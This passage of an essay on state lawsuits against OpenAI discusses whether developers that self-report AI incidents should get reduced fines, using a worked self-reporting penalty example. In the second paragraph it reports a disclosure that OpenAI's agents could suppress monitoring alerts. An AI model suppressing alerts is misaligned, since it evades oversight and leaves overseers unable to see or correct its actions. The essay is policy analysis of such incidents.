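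OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified. It said it had published technical and independent reports about the attack and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The states' claims are still allegations. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* reports that Florida's case, the oldest, has become partly a dispute about procedure, as OpenAI tries to keep it away from a state jury.

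### Should honest reports earn a discount?

California's complaint uses OpenAI's own disclosures against the company. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's October announcement that its agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. The state has good reason to use this evidence, but other developers may conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

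Suppose an incident would bring a fine of 100, and a developer that hides it has a 20% chance of being caught. Hiding the incident costs the developer 20 on average, while reporting it costs 100. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) proposes charging those who report themselves slightly less than they would expect to pay by hiding. If the fine for a reported incident were 19, the developer would report it. The developer would still have almost as much reason to prevent the incident, because the expected cost of an incident would fall only from 20 to 19.

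A smaller discount is enough when discovery is more likely. With a 60% chance of being caught, the developer would report an incident even if doing so cost it 59. Better audits therefore let a regulator learn about accidents without cutting penalties as much. The regulator should also give the discount only for prompt and complete reports, or developers will wait until someone is about to expose them. This is hard to arrange in the United States, where one agency may promise leniency while a dozen states can still sue.
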